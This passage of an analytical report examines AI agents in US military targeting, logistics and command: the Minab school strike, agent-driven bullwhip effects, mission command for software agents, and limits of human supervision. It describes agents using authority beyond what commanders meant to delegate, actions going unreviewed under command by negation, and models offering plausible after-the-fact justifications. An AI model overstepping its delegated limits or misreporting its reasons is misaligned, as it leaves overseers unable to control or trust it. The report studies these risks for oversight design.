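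The role of language models is also disputed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's figure is close to the total number of targets American forces struck that day, so it may reflect the output of the whole targeting system rather than Claude's alone.

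At this scale, even a low error rate matters. If one target record in 200 were badly out of date, 13,000 strikes would include 65 based on such records. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Those figures are old and measure only object identification, not whether a correctly identified building still has the use listed in a database.

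Maven also lets a much smaller staff do the targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion that had more than 2,000, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. Many of the 2,000 were probably moving data between systems, so losing them need not make targeting less careful. But a smaller cell has fewer people who might remember that a building has changed hands.

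### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, reports that the attack killed at least 157 people, most of them children, and wounded at least 95. Klare puts the toll at more than 170.

The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not yet directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's location had been struck. The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry's findings in late October, so nearly everything known about the cause comes from officials speaking anonymously.

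News accounts of the US missile strike on an Iranian school agree that the targeting information was out of date. A person familiar with the preliminary finding said that Central Command took the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The military had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed the building had since gained new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information identified a school there.

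The military had at least two chances to catch the error. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems involved did not share data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the target-development software repeatedly warned users to reverify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency." Both reports can be true, because a warning about the age of a record does not show that the building is now a school. Following up on the warning might have led someone to find out.

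Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence in the Minab strike showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The role of AI remains unresolved. Semafor's sources blamed people, and the investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were at fault. EconoTimes relays a later Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon review also told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. The headline overstates the finding, since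 the officials named AI as one of several factors and the Pentagon has released no conclusion. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that, in his opinion, a human made the final decision.

None of these reports establishes that a language-model agent proposed the school as a target or that agents passed the error to one another. A recommendation from Maven could have come from a ranking algorithm or from an entry that analysts had put on a target list years earlier. People failed to update the record, but the software could also have contributed by quickly turning records into recommended targets, leaving less time to discover the mistake.

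The strike is still relevant to agents because they could fail in the same way. Semafor notes that human reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Three agents reading the same record would have had no more reason to doubt it, even if they ran on different companies' models. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. An officer's approval adds little if the officer sees only the record on which the recommendation was based.

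Agents might also have prevented the strike. An agent with access to both systems could have found the analyst's 2019 note, searched public sources for the school and compared old satellite images with new ones. The comparison would have required only access to the images and an instruction to check. But someone would still have had to act on the result, and officials had reportedly ignored the warnings they already had. A stricter design would keep any target with an old record off the strike list until an analyst verified its current use from new evidence. That would slow the campaign, especially on its first day, when the military had the most targets to check.

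## What can go wrong in logistics?

Logistics covers supply, transport and maintenance, and each decision affects others up and down the supply chain, so a small misjudgment by one agent can grow as other agents respond to it. A planner can correct a wrong fuel estimate the next day, but by then trucks may have left because of it, and depots farther back may have placed orders to match. A transfer that looks routine can also remove a unit that a battle depends on.

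### What the tools do

Richard and colleagues describe an agent that tracks the status and readiness of every unit in a theater. It queries logistics feeds and reporting systems by itself, and when a unit finishes a task or takes losses, it proposes new assignments to the commander without being asked. It is unclear whether real tools work this way, because public descriptions rarely distinguish language-model agents from ordinary software. Stanley told Congress that his office is helping Indo-Pacific Command with a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, "an AI-native decision layer for sustainment and risk." He did not say whether it uses language models, and a purely numerical forecasting program could fit that description.

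Specialists at Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo worldwide, built about 33 apps inside Maven in the first two weeks of the Iran campaign, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarized those that affected the command, such as restrictions on bases and overflight. Another took about 15 seconds to summarize a day's movements, including how many were late, a job that used to take four or five people several hours. Vincent does not name the models, but both tools do the kind of work that language models do. Other products were dashboards, which need no language model. If the cable tool leaves out a report that a country has closed its airspace, nobody may notice, because people no longer read the hundreds of pages behind the summary.

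Other parts of the military are moving in the same direction. Konkel (2026) reports in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that the agency has nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously. Hlad (2026) reports in *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* that the Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theater. None of these accounts describes a chain of agents in which each orders supplies from the next, but researchers have tested that arrangement in simulated civilian supply chains.

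### The bullwhip effect

The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to vary more at each step up a supply chain. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing that families used diapers at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders varied widely and wholesalers' orders varied even more. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues list five causes: forecasting, long delivery times, ordering in batches, expected shortages and changing prices. All but changing prices are common in military supply. For example, a unit that expects rationing may ask for more than it needs.

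Forecasting alone can produce the effect. Suppose a brigade depot issues 100 tons of fuel a day and sets its target stock at twice the average daily issue of the last five days. One day it issues 110 tons. The five-day average rises by 2 tons, so the target rises by 4. The depot then orders 114 tons, 110 to replace what it issued and 4 to reach the new target. Five days later the busy day drops out of the average, and the depot orders only 96 tons.

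Drezner, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2000) worked out how much this way of ordering must amplify demand:

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Here L is the lead time and p is the number of periods in the average. An order placed on Monday evening that arrives on Wednesday morning has an L of 2. At the brigade depot, L = 2 and p = 5, so the ratio is at least 2.12.

If a division depot forecasts demand from the brigade's orders, it amplifies them again, and a theater base behind it does the same. All three can instead forecast from the fuel that the brigade actually issues. Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* gives formulas for both cases. The ratios for the stages multiply without shared data, but when the data is shared, the sum of the lead times replaces L in the formula. The table applies both formulas to the fuel example,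 and the order sizes show each depot's first response to the 110-ton day.

| Depot | Order, without shared data | Variance ratio | Order, with shared data | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | 114 tons | 2.1 | 114 tons | 2.1 |
| Division | 120 tons | 4.5 | 118 tons | 3.9 |
| Theater base | 127 tons | 9.5 | 122 tons | 6.3 |

When depots share data, none of them bases its forecast on another depot's forecast, but each still adjusts its own target whenever the average moves. Sharing helps more when deliveries are slow. If L were 5 at every stage, the ratio at the theater base would be at least 125 without shared data and 25 with it.

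The formula assumes that each day's demand is independent of the last. In combat, one day of heavy fuel use often follows another, and this correlation weakens the effect. With a correlation of 0.9 between successive days, the ratio for one stage falls from 2.12 to about 1.46. A depot could avoid the effect completely by refilling to the same fixed level every day, but it would run short when the pace of operations increased.

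Unlike the errors in the chain model, this amplification does not start with a mistake. Each depot calculates its orders correctly, so checking each order against the rule that produced it would find no errors.

### Agents in the beer distribution game

The beer distribution game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s that demonstrates the bullwhip effect. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory decide how much to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. The players try to minimize the whole chain's cost of holding stock and filling orders late.

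In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players in a 25-week supply-chain game with language-model agents and ran the game 30 times for each model. They also tested an orchestrator that had information on the whole chain and selected what to share with the agents, but placed no orders.

| Model | Average cost | Most expensive run | Standard deviation, as share of average | Change in average cost when all agents see current customer demand |
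|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% | −18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% | −25% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% | −7% |

Even without the orchestrator, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33 percent lower than the student teams', and Qwen's was 77 percent lower. The comparison is approximate because the two percentages imply different student averages, about 5,900 and 6,900.

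More information did not always help. When the orchestrator added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of volatility, costs fell by 69 percent for the older GPT-4o mini, but the stronger models did worse than with current demand alone. Data on stock levels and goods in transit helped little and often made the swings larger. By contrast, sharing inventory data reduced but did not eliminate the bullwhip effect among human players in a 2006 experiment described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025). A display designed for a headquarters' supply officers may therefore not suit its agents.

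Shared data also cannot remove variation that the agents create themselves. When Long and colleagues held customer demand at four units every week, orders still differed between runs, and the differences grew over time and further up the supply chain. They call this growth in run-to-run variance "agent bullwhip". Asking the model 10 or 100 times for each order and taking the most common answer did not help, because the answers shared the same errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring goods already on the way.

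Two other measures worked better. One was a limit on each agent's total spending, which cut average costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Long and colleagues report Qwen's saving as 3 percent in one place and 22 percent in another, but the limit more than halved Qwen's variation between runs. A military version would have to allow for real surges in demand, since a unit under attack may suddenly need several times its usual ammunition.

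The other measure was extra training. Long and colleagues trained one Qwen model on experience from all four positions in the chain, which lowered its average cost to 952 and the cost of its most expensive run to 1,353. Training a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone gave worse results than no extra training. They attribute the difference to feedback on the whole system's costs, but their main results rewarded each agent for its own later costs, so the pooled experience may have mattered more. If so, training a supply agent for each service on that service's records alone could make the joint supply chain worse.

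### Batches and missing orders

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested three small recent models in a similar four-company chain. The retailer's orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, and the supplier's varied 13 to 179 times as much. In the games without a disruption, a standard ordering formula also amplified the variation, by about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier. Much of the agents' amplification came from ordering in batches. One retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units over twelve periods, although nothing in the game made large orders cheaper. Customers still received at least 94 percent of what they ordered in every game, so a commander who looked only at deliveries to the front would miss swings like these farther back in the chain.

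The agents could post public messages, most of which reported orders, stock levels or forecasts. Amar ran no games without the message board, so the experiment cannot show whether the messages helped. Amplification at one company also varied by up to a factor of 17 between reruns with identical settings, which makes comparisons between the models unreliable.

In Amar's first round, when a model returned no usable answer, the software recorded an order of zero, and the next company responded as if its customer needed nothing. This fault could matter more in the field than in the laboratory, because a military network that lost its connection to a forward unit could also record zero and stop the unit's supplies just when it was cut off. The software should record "nothing needed" and "no answer received" separately.

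### When a shared warning backfires

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, used much stronger models. In normal weather, orders at every company varied less than customer demand, so the bullwhip effect is not inevitable with agents. These agents knew the range of customer demand and could see their own records from all previous days, which may have helped.

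The researchers then put a port between the factory and the importer. On day 11, every agent received a warning that a typhoon had a 50 percent chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update changed the chance to 70 or 30 percent. For comparison, a simple formula raised only the importer's stock, by the expected shortage, which was 6 units under the first warning (a 50 percent chance of losing three days' supply at 4 units a day). The table shows how much extra the agents ordered when the update put the typhoon on course for the port, and how the warning system changed their average costs across all outcomes.

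| Model | Extra orders, compared with the formula | Cost in normal weather | Change in cost from the warning | Demand sequences in which the warning raised costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times | 618 | +17 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | 686 | +26 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | 852 | +62 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | 1,051 | +169 | 10 of 10 |

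On average, the warning didn't help any of the models, even in runs where the port closed. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but those for Opus and Sonnet probably are not. Joo and colleagues tested only ten demand sequences, with one prompt and a low reasoning setting, so the models may rank differently under other conditions.

Part of the problem was that, in most of the chains, the retailer and wholesaler also stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. This drew goods away from the importer, the only company the closure would cut off. In the Sonnet chain, when the port closed after a 70 percent warning, the importer's backlog was three times as large as it would have been without a warning. The formula had the same weakness. Over 1,000 demand sequences, it roughly broke even when only the importer added stock, but lost 63 cost units per run when every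 company did.

Something similar could happen in the planning example if every depot received a warning that the port might close. Each depot would have a sensible reason to stock up, and together they could empty the base that had to supply them all during the closure. Warning more agents would make the problem worse unless the warning also specified which depot should hold the reserve.

An adversary might exploit this reaction by making a threat to a port look more likely than it is. False alarms accounted for 44 to 90 percent of the losses in the four language-model chains. Gen. Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command, has warned that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence," according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). He also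 wants AI to help make supply routes less predictable. That would make convoys harder to ambush, but people could have more trouble recognizing a strange route chosen by mistake.

### Two transfers that look alike

Logistics agents can also do harm with a single transfer that looks correct. In a hypothetical case from Richard and colleagues, an agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. The first sends a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second reassigns the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A screening unit watches for the enemy ahead of a larger force or on its flank, giving the force time to react. Losing it would expose the attackers when they are most vulnerable.

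A tester could easily treat the two moves as equivalent, because both proposals reassign a unit. Testers cannot try every possible action, so they usually sort actions into groups that should behave alike and test one from each group. If the tester picks the maintenance unit, the test shows that the agent found an available unit, moved it to a place that needed it and updated the records correctly, but the screening unit's move remains untested.

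The danger comes from the combination of a unit, its current task and the time, so listing every unit and data feed would not solve this. Suppose the logistics feed shows that the screening unit is fully fueled, near a road and not in contact with the enemy. It then looks like an excellent candidate for a transfer. The reason to leave it alone is in the attack plan, which the agent may not have read. As in the bridge example, an agent can disrupt someone else's plan while doing its own job well.

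Sending a vehicle-recovery team to the rear is harmless on most days, but on the morning of a river crossing it could leave a broken-down tank blocking the only bridge. Staff officers may also check such a transfer less closely than a proposed strike, because combat isn't mentioned in the request.

Richard and colleagues add that an agent can use whatever authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander meant to delegate it. If the software lets the agent issue transfer orders, permission to "keep units supplied" could in practice become permission to move the screen. A limit on the type of action would either allow both transfers or block both. To distinguish between them, the limit would have to depend on what the unit is doing and when, for example by requiring an operations officer's approval to move any unit that has a task in an attack planned for the next day.

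## Does decentralized command work with software agents?

No list of rules could cover every transfer a logistics agent might propose, because it would have to anticipate every combination of unit, task and time. Armies have the same problem with human subordinates, and many deal with it through mission command, a doctrine under which superiors state the intent and subordinates choose the method. The doctrine sets conditions for such delegation, and software agents meet some of them much better than others.

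### Mission command

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, traces decentralized command to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. The reformers realized that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, expected detailed plans to lose their value after the first major encounter with the enemy. He wanted orders to name the objective and leave the tactics to the officer on the spot. Germany wrote this approach, called *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888. The U.S. manual implements a NATO agreement on commanding allied land forces.

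Commanders delegate partly because they cannot know enough, or decide fast enough, to make every important decision themselves, and partly because messages may not get through. In July 1943, high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked wherever they landed, cutting communication lines, blocking roads and ambushing enemy troops. Some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure.

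Sicily was a favorable case for decentralized command because the small attacks helped without coordination. The manual calls for tighter control when several units must act in close sequence, as in a river crossing or an air assault. Much of the work in the planning example requires such sequencing, because a mistimed strike can cut the supply route.

Delegation can also include a check on whether the subordinate has understood. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan as early as possible. Sherman replied six days later and promised, among other things, to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant could tell from this that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted into the larger plan.

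### Detailed command and command by negation

Under detailed command, the superior specifies both the objective and the method, and subordinates who meet something unforeseen ask for new orders. The US Navy uses an intermediate approach, command by negation, in which an officer reports an intended action and carries it out unless a superior objects. This approach developed in the 1980s, when new sensors and satellite data threatened to overwhelm commanders directing every ship themselves. The US Army manual encourages subordinates to do much the same.

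The table applies the three approaches to an agent that controls a drone over the port when the enemy reserve starts to move.

| Approach | What the agent receives | What it does when the enemy moves | What it does if the link to headquarters fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed command | An order to keep the drone over the port until day five | Asks for a new order | Leaves the drone where it is |
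| Command by negation | Permission to act after giving notice | Announces that it will move the drone, then moves it unless someone objects | Depends on a rule that its designers have to choose |
| Mission command | The purpose, which is to keep the reserve away from the port | Moves the drone if that serves the purpose, and reports | Acts in the same way and reports later |

Command by negation suits fast software because the agent doesn't have to wait for approval. But a superior's silence counts as consent, and silence may only mean that nobody has read the agent's notice. An officer who needs two minutes to judge each notice can judge 30 an hour. If the agents send 200 in that hour, 170 actions go ahead without review.

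Silence can also mean that jamming blocked the notice. Designers could require an acknowledgment before the agent acts, but an agent that loses its link would then stop adapting, just when delegation is most useful.

### Do agents meet the conditions for delegation?

The manual lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A mission order states the result to achieve but not the method, and an agent can receive one because it is only text. Competence and written intent have close equivalents in software, but trust and much of shared understanding depend on accountability and experience that agents lack.

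Testers can measure an agent's competence, but its general ability is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular task. Nichols, who wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates, proposes qualifying them task by task, as the military does with people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Nichols reports that this length rose from four minutes in 2023 to more than 16 hours by August 2026. Yet one model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who has watched a captain run a river crossing can assume that the captain can read a map, but can't safely make that kind of assumption about an agent. Testers therefore have to check easy tasks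 too, and repeat the checks when the model changes.

Decentralized command requires commanders and subordinates to trust each other. Subordinates who doubt that their commander will back a sound decision tend to wait for orders. An agent has no career to protect, so its trust in the commander hardly matters. The commander's trust in the subordinate is harder to replace. A good test record may be enough for familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones the commander also relies on an officer's character and on knowing that the officer will have to answer for the result. Freestone, in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, argues that agents cannot be part of this relationship because they feel no guilt and cannot face a court-martial.

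Nichols agrees that giving an agent orders does not make it answerable, and concludes that the commander must own every risk. Under doctrine, commanders are already responsible for whatever their subordinates do. With agents, though, only the commander can be held to account. This may matter less for initiative than Freestone's argument suggests, because an officer who fears punishment may take too little initiative, and under the U.S. Army manual, commanders should stand behind good-faith mistakes in training.

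Shared understanding comes from common schooling, exercises and conversation. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an Army War College article, adds that everyone from squad leaders to senior officers needs a common ethos. Agents can all load the same doctrine, order and operating picture, and agents that run on the same model have more in common than any two officers. But being similar to one another doesn't make them similar to the commander, and it gives them the same blind spots.

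*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) proposes closing the gap with an inventory of shared reference points, stored as data and drawn partly from training and education, but the inventory could contain only what someone had recorded. Freestone cites avoiding casualties as an aim that orders often leave unstated. A current model would probably know that aim, but not that a particular commander distrusts night crossings after a bad experience two years ago.

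A commander can write a clear intent for an agent as easily as for an officer. The manual calls for no more than a brief paragraph, which soldiers two levels down can remember. An agent could work from 20 pages, and the extra detail would settle more cases in advance. But a longer text is more likely to contain contradictions, and if it prescribes enough of the method, it becomes detailed command.

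Disciplined initiative means following the plan until it no longer fits the situation, then acting within the intent and reporting. Before departing from the plan, a subordinate should consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of losing coordination with other units, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. Designers can program an agent with this procedure, but the agent first has to recognize that the plan no longer fits and act on that. Agents seldom did so in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. An agent also has to know what other units depend on.

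The manual tells subordinates who are unsure whether to ask or act to act, provided the action fits the commander's intent. This rule makes sense for officers who are inclined to hesitate. The Army's 1941 field manual warned that inaction would bring more severe censure than an error of judgment. An agent may instead act too readily, and copies of one program could make the same bad decision for forty units at once. Designers might reasonably have an agent ask when in doubt, at least while it can still reach someone.

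Someone has to decide how much risk a gain is worth. Designers can limit each agent's risk, for example to a 5 percent chance of causing a serious delay. But if 20 agents each accept that risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious delay is 64 percent, a figure no agent or officer chose. The commander has to set an acceptable total risk, and the staff has to divide it among the agents.

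### One intent, two readings

Suppose the commander in the planning example writes this intent: "Hold the port and the road so that the second brigade can land on day five and move inland at once." On day three, enemy aircraft damage both the docks and the main bridge, and jamming cuts the link to headquarters. The task force has one engineer company to make repairs and one air-defense battery. One agent assigns the engineers and another assigns the battery.

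The first agent treats the landing as the main purpose, because the brigade cannot move inland if it cannot get ashore, so it sends the engineers to the docks. The second treats the move inland as the main purpose, because a brigade stuck at the port is of little use, and sends the battery to the bridge.

| How the agents read the intent | Engineers | Air defense | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
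| Both put the landing first | Docks | Docks | The brigade lands on time but waits for the bridge |
| Both put the move inland first | Bridge | Bridge | The landing is slow, but units that get ashore can move |
| They differ | Docks | Bridge | The battery protects a broken bridge, and another air raid can undo the work at the docks |

Either reading would have produced a workable plan if both agents had adopted it. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) warns about this kind of divergent interpretation. Unlike the subagents in the earlier bridge problem, which each lacked the other's answer, these agents already have the same sentence, so sending it again would not help.

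The risk of disagreement increases with the number of agents. If each one independently has a 90 percent chance of putting the landing first, two agents will differ 18 percent of the time. With five agents, at least two will differ 41 percent of the time. Running them all on one model would probably make them agree more often, but it would also make it more likely that all five choose a reading the commander did not mean.

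Two officers could disagree in the same way. They would probably talk if they could still reach each other, and they might know from past exercises what this commander cares about most. The commander could have prevented the problem by adding, "If you cannot do both, the landing comes first," but would have had to foresee the conflict.

A back brief can reveal such conflicts in advance. The subordinate restates the order and explains how they plan to carry it out, much as Sherman did for Grant. A staff can question agents at greater length than human subordinates. Before the operation, it could put fifty situations to each agent, including one with damage to both the docks and the bridge, and compare the answers. The answers would not guarantee how an agent will act, because the same agent might respond differently on day three.

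### Is ordinary language good enough for orders?

Freestone argues that natural language will always be a poor way to command machines. People evolved to use it with rivals as well as allies, so it leaves room for vagueness and deceit. It also depends on context, since a listener has to work out what words like "she" and "those" refer to. In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning, and the programmer has to state everything the computer needs.

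Military orders fall somewhere in between. Armies make English more precise with standard formats, fixed vocabulary and readback, in which the receiver repeats the message. Misunderstandings still happen, and Freestone cites the vague orders behind the charge of the Light Brigade and at Gettysburg. An agent also has to convert English into exact software commands, and it can lose part of the intent when it does. Using a more capable model would not make the original order less ambiguous.

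Freestone therefore recommends limiting agents to low-stakes work such as summaries and translation, and barring them from issuing orders, interacting directly with command-and-control systems, or communicating with one another. The last restriction would rule out the planning team in the port example.

Parts of Freestone's argument are out of date. Freestone describes agents as far too unreliable for consumer use, which does not fit METR's recent results. The paper also treats the failure of earlier attempts at programming in plain English as evidence of a lasting problem, but agents now write working programs from English specifications. Misinterpretation is still a concern, however, because the most common fault in the missile software that Ron and colleagues tested was a departure from the specification.

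More fundamentally, removing all ambiguity would defeat the point of mission command. An order as complete as a computer program would have to specify what to do in every case, which Moltke thought impossible in war. A good statement of intent deliberately leaves the method open. In the port example, the harm came from ambiguity about the purpose, because the sentence named two goals without ranking them. A headquarters could put priorities, limits and the end state in a fixed format without prescribing the method. Freestone's own proposals for structured prompts and back briefs would help with this.

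### The case for giving agents intent

Intent can cover cases that a list of permitted actions misses. If the logistics agent had known the purpose of the attack, for example, it would have had a reason to leave the screening unit alone.

Another argument, from Lacey's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), is that AI could push warfare beyond the speed of human thought and make the commander's intent decisive. If so, commanders will need agents that can interpret intent well, but that doesn't show that such agents exist.

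In the exchange Jensen and Kwon describe, a soldier might state the objective, the wider purpose, and any limits and preferences. The machine can reply with an estimate of the mission's chance of success given the force's current readiness, which could expose an unrealistic order early. Jensen and Kwon say this requires the soldier and the machine to share the same points of reference, so it depends on the inventory they want the Army to build.

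Since 2023, Nichols has run dozens of agents at home on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers. They search for underpriced AI hardware around the clock and keep working within his intent when he is unreachable. He says he learned to write intent for them through trial and error. His experience shows that a person can delegate a standing task to agents, at least to that person's own satisfaction. It is weak evidence that a headquarters could do the same, because mistakes there are far more serious than a missed bargain and several people's intents have to be compatible.

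### Good judgment or a misreading?

Under detailed command, any unapproved departure from the order is a fault, so a supervisor can find it by comparing the order with what happened. This check doesn't work under mission command, which requires subordinates to depart from a plan that no longer fits the situation.

Suppose the link to headquarters returns after six hours, and the commander finds that the supply agent has sent a fuel convoy to the port instead of to the lead battalion. Perhaps a new report showed that the battalion had halted, while the port needed fuel to unload the second brigade. Or perhaps the agent took "hold the port" to mean that the port always comes first. The convoy's movements would be the same in both cases, so the commander could not use them to tell which explanation was right. The outcome may not show this either, because a misreading can turn out well by luck,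 and the commander may then trust the agent with more.

To find out whether a new report changed an agent's decision, engineers could restore the agent's saved state, remove the report and run the decision again. Since results vary between runs, they would have to run it repeatedly with and without the report. If the agent sent a convoy to the port in 18 of 20 runs with the report and 17 of 20 without it, the report hardly mattered. If it sent the convoy there in only 2 of 20 runs without the report, the report was probably the reason. Few commanders would have time for this test during a battle, and it would not show whether the agent had responded to the report sensibly.

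Asking the agent for an explanation is quicker but less reliable, because a language model can write a plausible justification for a decision made for some other reason. It would be more useful for the agent to record, when it acts, which fact has changed and which part of the intent the new action serves. Officers could then check whether the fact had changed and whether they agree with the agent's reading of the intent. Human subordinates can also invent reasons afterward, but a commander who has worked with an officer for years has more evidence for judging the explanation.

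### Three designs for a staff with agents

In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a study for CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) compare three ways to divide a headquarters' work between people and agents. They argue that the present staff system, with its separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and so on, has changed little since Napoleon and is too slow.

| Design | What people do | What agents do |
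|---|---|---|
| Networked Staff | Small sections review the work of their own agents | Each agent handles one function, such as intelligence or logistics, and passes results to the others |
| Relational Staff | A commander or a few "switchers" choose among complete plans | Competing teams of agents each carry out the whole planning process |
| Adaptive Staff | A small staff guides a planning agent | The planning agent develops options, and operations agents adjust them for readiness, supply and the enemy's likely movements, then send back the results |

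To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini assess each one against three campaigns from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a missile bombardment and an amphibious landing. They ran the same prompts several times on each model and compared the answers. They also held three workshops in which experienced officers helped develop and stress-test the designs. The Adaptive Staff scored highest with every model and in every campaign.

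Jensen later wrote in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven’t changed much* (2025) that this design "outperformed alternatives in each case." The models were predicting how each design would perform, although his wording suggests that working staffs were compared. Some of the answers assumed abilities that a test would need to establish, such as AI analysis that recognizes Chinese naval movements early enough to counter them. Agreement among the three models adds limited support, since models from different companies often make the same errors. The models may also have favored this design because its description emphasized adaptation and feedback.

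The study also has ties to organizations with an interest in its subject. According to CSIS's summary page for Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer works at Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge. Jensen and Strohmeyer describe the comparison as a proof of concept and call for several years of wargames between competing staff designs.

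The analysis of weaknesses is more useful than the ranking. The Networked Staff has no clear authority to settle disputes, so its agents could form conflicting interpretations of the battle and send forces to the wrong places, as the two agents did at the port. The Relational Staff leaves the choice between plans to a person, which should prevent that conflict if each plan is consistent. But it depends on a few highly trained people, and an enemy could jam their communications, deceive them or kill them.

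The Adaptive Staff's feedback could reveal a disagreement sooner if the operations agents report how they understood the intent as well as what they changed. If they report only that the engineers are at the docks and the battery is at the bridge, the staff has to notice for itself that the two moves serve different purposes.

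## Can human commanders catch the errors in time?

All three staff designs rely on people to notice the agents' errors. So does the Pentagon, whose assurances about its AI systems depend on the commander who makes the final decision. But a commander can approve a recommendation without being able to judge it.

### What supervision requires

Richard and colleagues draw the conditions for effective supervision from research on people who oversee vehicles, robots and other automated systems. A supervisor needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing and where it is likely to fail, the authority to stop it, enough time to act, and a manageable workload. All four conditions are harder to meet when agents delegate tasks to one another.

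The officer in the planning example sees three finished courses of action, but not the briefs the subagents received or the parts of their answers that the orchestrator left out. Training helps less than it would with a radar set, because the agents' memory and models can change after the training ends. Displays that show how a system reached its answer tend to improve operators' awareness and performance. But some also increase operators' workload, and a plausible explanation can make people rely more on a wrong answer.

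Authority gets complicated when the agents belong to different organizations. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a national system joins a coalition's network and brings its own rules of engagement, classification rules and chain of approval. An American officer who spots a bad fuel estimate from an ally's agent could reject the plan built on it, but might have no power to stop the agent from sending the same estimate to everyone else.

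Agents can pass an error along in seconds, so several of them may have used it before anything appears on an officer's screen. People who monitor a system also notice failures later than people who do the work themselves, and they need time to understand the situation before they can step in. In studies of remote supervision, the time available was one of the strongest predictors of whether a person could take over successfully, and it often mattered more than experience. A headquarters therefore can't count on experienced officers to make up for a lack of time.

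The staff's review workload depends on how fast the software produces recommendations, not on how many officers are available to read them. An agent that proposes a transfer whenever a unit's status changes will propose the most transfers during the heaviest fighting, when the staff has the least time to review each one.

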